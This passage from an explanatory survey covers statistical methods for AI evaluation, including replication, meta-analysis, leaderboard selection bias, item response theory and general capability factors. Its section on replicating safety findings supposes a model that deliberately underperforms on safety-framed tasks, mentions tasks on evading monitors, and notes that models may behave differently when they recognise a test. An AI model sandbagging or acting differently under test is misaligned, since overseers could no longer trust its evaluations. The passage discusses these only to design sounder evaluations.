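Tests on harder puzzles have added less to the argument. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) found that o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 17.0% on puzzles with longer rules, wider ranges of values and simulated uncertainty about what the pictures show. The drop is hard to interpret without human scores on these puzzles.

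After several rounds, the two sides largely agree on what these models got right and wrong. They still disagree about whether a failure on an unfamiliar layout is evidence that a model can't reason by analogy or only that it lacks some other skill the test requires. More replications of the same puzzles won't settle that. The models are also several generations old, so their failures are poor evidence about what models can do in late 2026.

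### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Another well-known claim is that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Wei and colleagues described many examples in 2022 and called the abilities "emergent". If the claim is right, developers can't use tests on small models to predict what a larger one will be able to do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump.

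Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Model | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 0.1% |
| Small | 70% | 2.8% |
| Medium | 80% | 10.7% |
| Large | 90% | 34.9% |
| Largest | 98% | 81.7% |

The share of correct digits rises fairly steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the jump look sharper. On 200 problems, the smallest model would score exactly zero about 82% of the time, so readers might conclude that it had no ability.

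Researchers who have the saved answers can check this explanation without rerunning any model, by rescoring the answers with credit for each correct digit. The jump came from the metric if the curve becomes smooth, but something else must explain it if the curve stays abrupt on a large test. The formula is only a rough guide because real errors are often related. For example, a mistake in carrying a digit can spoil the next one.

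The reply gives reason to doubt that the jump was unpredictable. To test this, a forecaster can fit a curve to the small models' digit scores and, before anyone runs a larger model, predict how many whole answers it will get right. The jump still matters in practice, because someone who needs the exact answer to a calculation gets little use from the medium model and a lot from the largest.

### Replicating safety findings

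Safety research also includes claims about how models behave under certain conditions, and mistakes in these claims can have serious consequences. Suppose a developer gives its new model matched coding tasks. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the prompt describes the work as safety research and 16% when it describes the work as capabilities research. The developer's previous model shows no gap.

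Matching the tasks is a good design because a difference in difficulty is then unlikely to explain the gap. A replication would still need about 490 graded items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%. This assumes unrelated items and no pairing, and related items would require a larger sample.

The choice of model matters even more. A team that repeated this experiment with the previous model would find no effect and might call the finding false. Likewise, the failure to replicate sandbagging in 2024 is no reason to assume that today's models never underperform on purpose.

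The whole gap might also come from a few ethically doubtful tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. A replication should therefore include safety tasks that raise no such doubts. If the gap disappears on those, the problem is limited to the doubtful tasks and needs a different remedy than a general tendency to do safety research badly would.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that measurement supports. For example, if a model can spot errors that testers planted in a laboratory protocol, that is not direct evidence that it can help someone find out why a real experiment failed.

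Models may also act differently when they recognize a test. Good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use. Recognition makes replication harder too, because descriptions of a published test can end up in the training data of later models. If a newer model behaves well in the original scenario, it may have improved or recognized the scenario. New scenarios that resemble ordinary use help distinguish these explanations, though testers can't be sure a model hasn't recognized those too.

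Replications of safety findings are scarce, and researchers disagree about how far secrecy prevents them. Developers often keep the details of a test private so they can reuse it. Some researchers argue that this makes many results impossible to replicate. Others reply that it only makes replication harder, since a second team can follow the published method and invent the missing details. They think these changes improve the replication, because if an effect disappears when an unreported detail changes, the original paper overstated how general the effect was.

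The second view is right about successful replications, because an effect that holds under new details is not confined to the old ones. Failures are harder to interpret. They may show that the published claim was too broad, even though the original team could have observed what it reported. The new details may also be at fault, for instance if a badly worded prompt confuses the model. It is therefore best to run the original version as well, if necessary by giving a trusted outsider confidential access to it. Lewis and Mitchell could do this because the original puzzles were available. They matched GPT-3's published scores on the letter puzzles before changing the alphabet, so a faulty copy of the test is unlikely to explain the drop in scores that followed.

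## Combining results across studies

Suppose five teams test whether telling a model to check its answer before finishing improves its accuracy. They report gains of 12, 9, 1, 0 and −2 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2. Two teams conclude that the instruction works, and three conclude that it does nothing. A meta-analysis uses all five results to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies between studies.

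### From the question to the prediction interval

Most of the work comes before calculating a combined result. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviewers, opens with a section titled "Do not start here!" The analyst first has to settle the question, including which comparisons count. In this example, a study might count only if it gave the same model the same items with and without the instruction. The analyst then searches for every study that qualifies, including unpublished ones.

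Next, the analyst puts each result on a common scale, called the effect size. Percentage points are easy to read, but they can make studies look more different than they are. If an instruction doubles the odds of a correct answer, a model at 50% rises to 67%, while a model at 95% rises only to 97%. Deeks and colleagues report that ratios, such as the odds ratio, tend to be more consistent across medical studies than differences in percentage points.

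The pooled effect is a weighted average in which precise studies count for more. In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, a study with result *y<sub>i</sub>* and standard error SE<sub>i</sub> gets the weight *w<sub>i</sub>* = 1/SE<sub>i</sub>², and

pooled effect = Σ*w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*, with standard error 1/√(Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*).

The five invented studies are equally precise, so the pooled effect is their plain average, 4 points. Its standard error is 2/√5 = 0.9, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 5.8. This calculation assumes that all five studies measured the same true effect, which is very unlikely when their results are as far apart as 12 and −2. The interval is therefore weaker evidence for a modest gain than it appears.

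A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect differ between studies and estimates the variance of the true effects, τ². The five gains have a variance of 37.5. Chance accounts for only 4 of this (the squared standard error), so τ² is about 33.5. The share of the variation that chance doesn't explain is

*I*² = τ² / (τ² + SE²) = 33.5 / 37.5 = 89%.

When the standard errors differ, software estimates τ² with a more complicated formula. The random-effects weights are 1/(SE<sub>i</sub>² + τ²). The average is still 4, but its standard error rises to √(37.5/5) = 2.7, and the interval becomes −1.4 to 9.4. This interval is probably still too narrow, because five studies give only a rough estimate of τ². A common correction widens it to −3.6 to 11.6.

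All these intervals describe the average effect. Someone about to try the instruction on a new task would rather know what effect to expect there, and for that the analyst calculates a prediction interval:

pooled effect ± *t* × √(τ² + SE<sub>pooled</sub>²).

The multiplier *t* depends on the number of studies. For five studies, the original 2009 formula gives 3.18, so the interval runs from about −16 to 24 points. Deeks and colleagues use a slightly different multiplier, which gives −14 to 22. Either way, the five studies hardly constrain what would happen in a sixth. The exact endpoints are also unreliable. In simulations, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*) found that with few studies, many such intervals cover almost every true effect while others cover far fewer than 95%.

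### Where chain-of-thought prompting helped

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to reason step by step. It covers all 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Of these, 110 compared the technique with direct answers, and together they contained 1,218 comparisons.

Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it. Some of the apparent exceptions also fit this pattern. BIG-Bench Hard, which Sprague and colleagues had classed as a mixed benchmark, showed a large gain, but it consists mostly of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems.

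Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K but were close to zero on common-sense questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The technique mainly helped models carry out calculations, and handing the calculation to a separate program worked better still.

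Vaugrante and colleagues found no average benefit in their replication, but that result and these gains can both be right. Their plain prompt let the model show its working anyway, while Sprague and colleagues used prompts for direct answers and checked that the answer came early in the output. The replication also included only one arithmetic benchmark.

The analysis is simpler than the one in the worked example. Sprague and colleagues averaged the results within each paper and category, so that a paper with a hundred comparisons would not dominate the others, but they did not weight papers by precision. The lack of weighting matters little for a contrast as large as 12 points against less than one. The finding is now mostly of historical interest because it describes models from 2024 and earlier, and many later models reason at length without being prompted to.

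### Extracting results automatically

Reading thousands of papers by hand takes so long that a review can be out of date by the time it appears. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used language models for most of the work of scanning more than 300,000 papers posted in 2023 and 2024 on arXiv, a public archive. A program extracted the tables from each paper's source file, and a language model selected those with benchmark results for four target models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro). GPT-4o then turned each result into a record with the dataset, model, prompting method, number of worked examples, metric and score. It also searched the rest of the paper for details missing from the table and wrote a description of each dataset.

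The resulting database, LLMEvalDB, holds 18,127 records from 1,737 papers. Two doctoral students checked 40 of the records. The model and metric were always right, the score was right 98.8% of the time, and the dataset and number of examples were right 95% of the time. The prompting method, which any study of prompting depends on most, was right only 86.3% of the time, and with just 40 records checked, the true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 94%.

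Experts needed almost eight minutes to extract the results from one table, which comes to about 350 hours for all 2,694 tables. The automated process took a day and cost less than $500. Park and colleagues estimate that it saved more than 93% of the labor, which matches the difference between 24 hours and 350. The saving in human time may be larger because the 350 hours don't include finding the papers, though someone still has to check the records.

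Park and colleagues tested the database by repeating the chain-of-thought analysis. The average gains of 14.6 points on mathematics and 8.9 on symbolic tasks were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the 2.4-point gain on logic was not. The database therefore reproduced two of the three main gains. Some of the same papers probably went into both analyses, so the agreement is better evidence that the extraction works than that the finding is true.

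The new finding was that in-context examples, which are worked examples placed in the prompt, helped with coding and with tasks that involve images or sound, but only modestly with mathematics. When the model was already reasoning step by step, examples added a median of 3.0 points, and using more examples instead of fewer added 3.1. Park and colleagues conclude that having examples matters more than how many there are. That doesn't follow from these figures, because using more examples added about as much as having them at all.

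Some of the gain from examples may also come from how answers are scored. Cheng and colleagues showed that examples can raise a model's score just by getting it to put answers in a format the harness can read. If many papers used such a harness, pooling their results would preserve the error.

A later experiment, *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), found effects in both directions. It treated each task as a study and pooled the tasks within each science. Examples lowered accuracy by 12.8 points in economics and raised it by 13.1 in geoscience. The average of those two figures is almost zero, which would be misleading for either field. Even within each field, *I*² was above 90%.

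### Why AI results are hard to pool

The usual formulas assume that studies are independent, as drug trials on different patients are. AI studies repeatedly test the same few models on the same few benchmarks, so an odd set of items in GSM8K affects every paper that uses the benchmark. Correlation between studies widens an interval by the same rule as correlation between items. If the errors of the five studies in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, the fixed-effect interval would widen from 2.2–5.8 to about 1.0–7.0. Shared errors also make studies agree more than independent ones would, so *I*² comes out too low.

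Analysts can handle part of this with a three-level model, which separates variation between papers from variation among results within a paper. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) uses one for 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. It attributes about 71% of the variation to differences between studies and 29% to differences within them. But grouping results by paper doesn't account for the overlap between two papers that test the same model on the same items. Analysts would need further terms for shared models and benchmarks, and many more studies to estimate them.

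Missing information is also a serious problem when combining results. In LLMEvalDB, 30% of the records lack a prompting method and half lack the number of examples, usually because the paper didn't report them. Shared result formats make these gaps easier to see, but they can't recover settings that were never recorded.

LLMEvalDB also has no field for the standard error, which an analyst needs to weight studies by precision. The analyst can estimate it from the accuracy and the number of items, but the estimate doesn't account for pairing or any grouping of the items.

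Finally, models change while the evidence accumulates. Park and colleagues excluded the reasoning models that were new at the time because too few papers had tested them. An average over GPT-4 and its successors may not describe any model still in use, so the analyst should at least check whether the effect changes with release date.

### Benchmarks that overlap

Combining benchmarks into one ranking can cause the same double counting. If a collection has five tests of competition mathematics and one of translation, weighting them equally makes the ranking mostly about mathematics. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) proposes a way to keep all the tests but limit the influence of similar ones.

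They start with scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with only 10.3% of the table filled in. For each benchmark they fit an S-shaped curve that links a model's general ability to its expected score, so that easy and hard tests can share one scale. (Capability indices use similar curves.) A language model then converts the description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, and the distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* between two lists measures how much the descriptions differ. The weight of benchmark *i* is

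*u<sub>i</sub>* = 1 / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−*d<sub>ij</sub>*² / 2*h*²),

where *h* sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark with no near neighbors gets a weight of about 1. Five identical ones get 1/5 each, so together they count once.

Lin and Lin tested the method by adding four copies of a benchmark and recomputing the ranking. Ideally, the ranking would not change, but models shifted by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the method's weights.

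However, the advantage reversed when only a quarter of the models that had reported the original also reported the copies. If a model had a score on the original but not on the copies, that score received only a fifth of its proper weight. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it reported. At that level of overlap, the average shift was then 0.15 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights.

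The method makes rankings more stable but not clearly more accurate. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and used the rest to predict how models would rank on the hidden ones. Using the full collection instead of ten selected benchmarks improved the predictions, but the new weights did no better than equal ones. One reason may be that tests with similar descriptions aren't necessarily redundant. Two algebra tests with entirely different problems give more information about algebra than one test listed twice, but the method may discount both cases about equally.

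### Picking the best of many attempts

No weighting scheme can correct for results that the analyst never sees. Suppose a company trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each on 500 items with a standard error of 1.8 points, and publishes only the best score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the center, so the published score will be too high by about

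1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points.

With 27 variants, the best score is about 3.6 points too high. These figures assume that the variants' errors are unrelated, but variants of one model tend to get the same items right by chance, so their scores differ less. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of ten variants would score about 2 points too high.

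Chatbot Arena ranks models publicly using votes from users, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Companies could test variants privately without publishing all the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants in the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

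Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model in the ranking to test the effect of chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organization behind the ranking, correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. The reported intervals suggest a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so picking the better of two would add about 6 points on average, and picking the best of ten would add about 17.

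The two sides also disagreed about a simulation in which private testing added far more. Singh and colleagues give its result as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, adds that it fails to distinguish between the gain from finding a better variant and the gain due to luck. Only the gain due to luck is a bias, because helping a company find better variants is part of a benchmark's job. Arena estimates this bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in.

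Arena is probably right about how much of a score is due to luck. But its main defense, that fresh votes correct the score, doesn't apply to an ordinary benchmark, where the items stay the same and a lucky score is never corrected. Even in Arena, fresh votes don't show whether a company chose the most useful variant or the one whose style voters happened to like. For companies that had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

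Outsiders rarely know how many model variants a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tried before a published lead would no longer be statistically significant. Of 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 had leads too small to be significant even if each developer had tried only one variant. One of the remaining three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three.

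The effect of selection depends on how closely the variants' scores are correlated, which is easy to get wrong. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 across all items pooled together but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark supplied less than a tenth of the items but most of the noise in the average. Using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the effect of selection by more than half.

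Selective publication biases a research literature in a similar way. If the teams that found gains of 1, 0 and −2 points had not published, a meta-analyst would see only the gains of 12 and 9. The pooled gain would be 10.5 points instead of 4, and the two studies would agree so closely that nothing would look wrong.

Analysts look for missing studies by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, since small studies need a large effect to reach significance. Different tests often give conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a significant imbalance on one test (*p* = 0.018) but no sign of missing studies on another. With few and varied studies, neither result is strong evidence.

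### Committing in advance

Preventing selective reporting is better than estimating it afterwards. In *preregistration*, researchers publish a dated plan with their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, the researchers explored one part of their data, wrote down 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, and then evaluated the other part once. Nine came out exactly as registered, and without the plan, readers would have had no way to know about the other four.

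Preregistration has a weakness when the subject is a language model, because a researcher can try twenty prompts on the model and then preregister the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest preregistering the study for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher chooses the prompts and analysis using current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying release.

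Thomas and colleagues tested whether false findings produced with one model would recur with the next, using two tasks where any positive finding had to be false. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models compared food diaries from two days to find a drop in calories that hadn't happened. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced the false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They then preregistered the experiment, and six of the seven manipulations that produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next.

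The diary result is only weak evidence that deliberate manipulation doesn't carry over, because a combination could easily succeed by chance. A combination counted as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of cases. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky success would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. This is not an argument against the protocol, which should stop lucky findings as well as manipulated ones.

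The protocol suits studies that use a model as a tool, for example to sort documents, but works less well for studies of the model's own behavior. If a prompting effect disappears in the next model, the original finding may have been false, or the new model may respond differently to the prompt.

### An average or an explanation

When studies disagree, the analyst can report the average and the spread, or try to find out why they differ. Suppose the two teams that found gains of 12 and 9 points used arithmetic problems, while the other three used factual questions. The average gain is then 10.5 points for arithmetic and −0.3 points for factual questions, and the differences within each group are no larger than chance would produce. The overall average of 4 points is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on either kind of task.

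*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which treats 126 configurations of software agents as separate studies, points out that a high *I*², such as 80%, can mean that all the effects are positive but differ in size, or that some are positive and others negative. In the first case, the average effect is still useful for deciding whether to adopt a technique. In the second, it can be misleading, and Deeks and colleagues advise that it may be better not to pool the results.

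An analyst who looks hard enough can nearly always find an explanation for why studies' results differ. There are 15 ways to split five studies into two groups, and the studies will differ in model size, prompt wording, harness and many other ways. Deeks and colleagues recommend choosing the possible explanations before looking at the results. They also advise against meta-regression, which relates the effect size to features of the studies, when there are fewer than ten studies. An explanation found afterwards is a hypothesis that needs to be tested on new data. The chain-of-thought pattern has better support than most because Sprague and colleagues checked it with their own experiments.

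For most users of AI results, an explanation that passes such a check is more useful than a precise average, which depends on what researchers happened to study. If 80% of a company's requests are factual questions and 20% are arithmetic, the expected gain from the checking instruction is 0.2 × 10.5 + 0.8 × (−0.3), or about 1.9 points, less than half the pooled figure. The company could gain more by using the instruction only for arithmetic.

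## Statistical models of what many benchmarks share

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

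AI models may differ in a single general ability that helps with every task. Analysts can use a statistical model to estimate this ability from a pattern of scores, treating it as a *latent variable*, a quantity that can't be observed directly.

### From answers to abilities

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. The two-parameter version is

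*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*P* is the probability that a model gets the item right, and *θ* (theta) is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. The item's discrimination, *a*, measures how steeply that chance rises around that point. If *a* is the same for every item, this is essentially the mixed model that NIST uses for generalized accuracy.

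Suppose *a* = 1 and a model improves from *θ* = 2 to *θ* = 3:

| Item | Chance at *θ* = 2 | Chance at *θ* = 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = 0) | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Hard (*b* = 3) | 27% | 50% | 23 points |

The same improvement looks three times as large on the hard item. On an extremely hard item with *b* = 8, the gain would be less than half a point. Progress can therefore look slow on a benchmark that is too easy or too hard.

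To estimate *θ*, the analyst finds the ability that makes the model's actual answers most probable. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model gets only the hardest one wrong. If its ability were 0, the probability of this pattern would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.32. The probability would be 0.47 for an ability of 1 and 0.25 for an ability of 3. It is highest for an ability of about 1.2, which is the estimate.

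In practice the analyst doesn't know the difficulties either, so software estimates all the unknowns together. An item counts as hard if able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard items. These estimates depend on each other, but software can still make them because a table of 100 models and 1,000 items holds 100,000 results, and the formula has only 2,100 unknowns (one for each model and two for each item).

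The calculation assumes that the items are related only through the ability they measure. Grouped items, such as questions about the same passage, therefore make the estimate of *θ* look more precise than it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score depends on its capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to *a*. The index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

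The main purpose of a statistical model of this kind is to compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, because developers stopped using the old benchmarks when they became too easy. But some AI models from the years between were tested on both old and new benchmarks. Their scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are, which puts all the AI models on one scale.

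Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, but only about 13 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to its own difficulty better, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes contain little information.

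The formula would work just as well if Epoch added 50 points to every capability and difficulty, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Whether a point on such a scale means anything is a question for a later section.)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Its 1,324 scores covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. That is a close fit, but it was measured on the same scores used to estimate the capabilities.

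A fairer test uses results from outside the index. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a task can take a person before the model's success rate drops below a set level. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for checking. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, while the median single benchmark accounted for 62%. Some of this fit is to be expected, because almost any test ranks models released years apart in the same order. But single benchmarks benefit from this too, and the index still did better than most of them.

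Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

### Factor analysis and the general factor

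Item response theory starts from answers, while *factor analysis* usually starts from the correlations between tests. In its simplest form, each test score (on a standardized scale) is

score on test *j* = *λ<sub>j</sub>* *g* + error<sub>j</sub>.

Here *g* is a factor that all the tests share, and *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the *loading* of test *j*, or how strongly its score depends on *g*. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

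Suppose mathematics and science scores correlate at 0.72, mathematics and coding at 0.63, and science and coding at 0.56. In a one-factor model, the loading for mathematics is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9, and the loadings for science and coding are 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49) / 3 = 65% of the variation in the scores.

This arithmetic nearly always works with three tests, so success is not evidence that the factor exists. With four or more tests, the correlations can contradict the theory. For example, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4.

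Psychologists call a factor that affects every test a *general factor*. Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the largest component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human tests.

Studies of AI models have found general factors ranging from moderate to very strong. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two of the earliest studies. Burnell and colleagues found three correlated factors among 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models. Krakauer analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for 90%.

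Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts this share at about half for the scores behind the ECI. The analysis used principal components, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variation. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to this component because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The component was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with the errors that Ho and colleagues found.

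### What a reliability of 0.97 means

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed individual answers from about 4,280 models on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six theories of how the answers are related and preferred the *bifactor* model, in which each answer depends on a general ability *g* and a separate skill *s* for the item's benchmark:

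*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a<sub>g</sub>* *g* + *a<sub>s</sub>* *s* − *b*))).

The leaderboard had too many items to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis on hundreds of small random sets of items and combined the results. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the bifactor model scored 0.84, while a model with six unrelated abilities and no general factor scored 0.34. When they shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, the bifactor model's fit fell only to 0.80, so the benchmark labels contribute little once the model includes a general factor. The original fit is also below the usual standard of 0.95, and some pairs of items were related in ways that none of the six theories explained.

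To find out how far results from the leaderboard generalize, they used *generalizability theory*, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. A generalizability coefficient is

*G* = true variance / (true variance + error variance),

and the claim determines what counts as error. If the claim is that some models are better than others, variation that changes the ranking from one benchmark to the next is error. A difference in difficulty between benchmarks is not, because it affects every model.

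Models are grouped by architecture, contributor and type of tuning. In the published results, stable differences between these groups make up 27.2% of the variation, and everything that can change the groups' ranking makes up 29.8%. These figures give a coefficient of 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.298) = 0.48 for a ranking based on one benchmark. Averaging over six benchmarks divides the 0.298 by six and raises the coefficient to about 0.85.

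The paper's most striking coefficient, 0.97, is about the effect of model size. It is

*R* = *β*² / (*β*² + *τ*²),

where *β* is the average rise in *g* when the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) grows tenfold, and *τ*² is how much that rise varies. The average rise was 1.05 units, so a coefficient of 0.97 implies a standard deviation of just under 0.2. The general factor therefore increases with size very consistently. This does not mean that a leaderboard ranking is 97% reliable.

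It is less clear whether the rise is consistent across contributors or across sets of items. Hardy and colleagues describe *τ*² in one place as variation between contributors and in another as variation between random sets of items, but their detailed formula uses the sets of items. The 0.97 is therefore better evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the choice of items than that it holds for every developer. A similar coefficient for ordinary benchmark scores was only 0.53, because the effect of size differed widely between benchmarks and contributors, though the two coefficients aren't directly comparable.

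Ranking the models by *g* gave much the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for *g*. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise. Some of those models may also have been tuned for particular skills, such as following instructions, which raises their leaderboard average but not their *g*. A customer who needs those skills might reasonably prefer the leaderboard's ranking.

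### Safety tests that also measure reasoning

A single general factor can also hide important differences. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) looks for several abilities at once, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. It uses a multidimensional form of item response theory, in which each question has a separate discrimination for each ability.

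Suppose a question has a discrimination of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, and a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of safety would raise the chance to 57%, while one more unit of reasoning would raise it to 82%. The question would mostly measure reasoning, whatever its author intended.

Ai2 gave the program no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The program found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually group with safety tests, depended much more on reasoning. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to work out who did what without relying on stereotypes about age. A model may therefore score low because it failed to follow the story.

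Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, also depended more on reasoning than on safety, but models that reasoned better scored lower. This is because the benchmark counts refusing or failing to supply the knowledge as the desired result. A weak model can therefore look safe because it doesn't know the answers.

Some benchmarks contained questions that measured different things. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts mainly measured safety, while the harmless ones, which check for needless refusals, were more closely related to reasoning. A developer who saw only the average score couldn't tell whether safety or reasoning had improved.

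Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions, so they aren't an accident of one run of the software. Finding them again with new models or benchmarks would be a harder test. The dimensions' names also need to be interpreted with care, because the software only finds patterns in the answers and people name them.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger language models tend to do better on nearly everything. *Scaling laws* are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. A general factor might therefore be an indirect measure of size.

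Kearns argues that neither of the two usual ways to estimate abilities accounts for both the AI model's size and measurement error. Ordinary factor models ignore size, so their main factor is often a proxy for it. A recent kind of scaling-law model connects size to abilities, but it extracts the abilities with principal components, which don't account for measurement error. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format, the effect of the format becomes part of the estimated ability.

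Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches. In it, an AI model's size influences several abilities, those abilities influence its test scores, and each test has its own error. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

An ordinary factor model of these scores had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. But the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) in a version that left size out and only allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores. Allowing for the S-shaped curve therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference.

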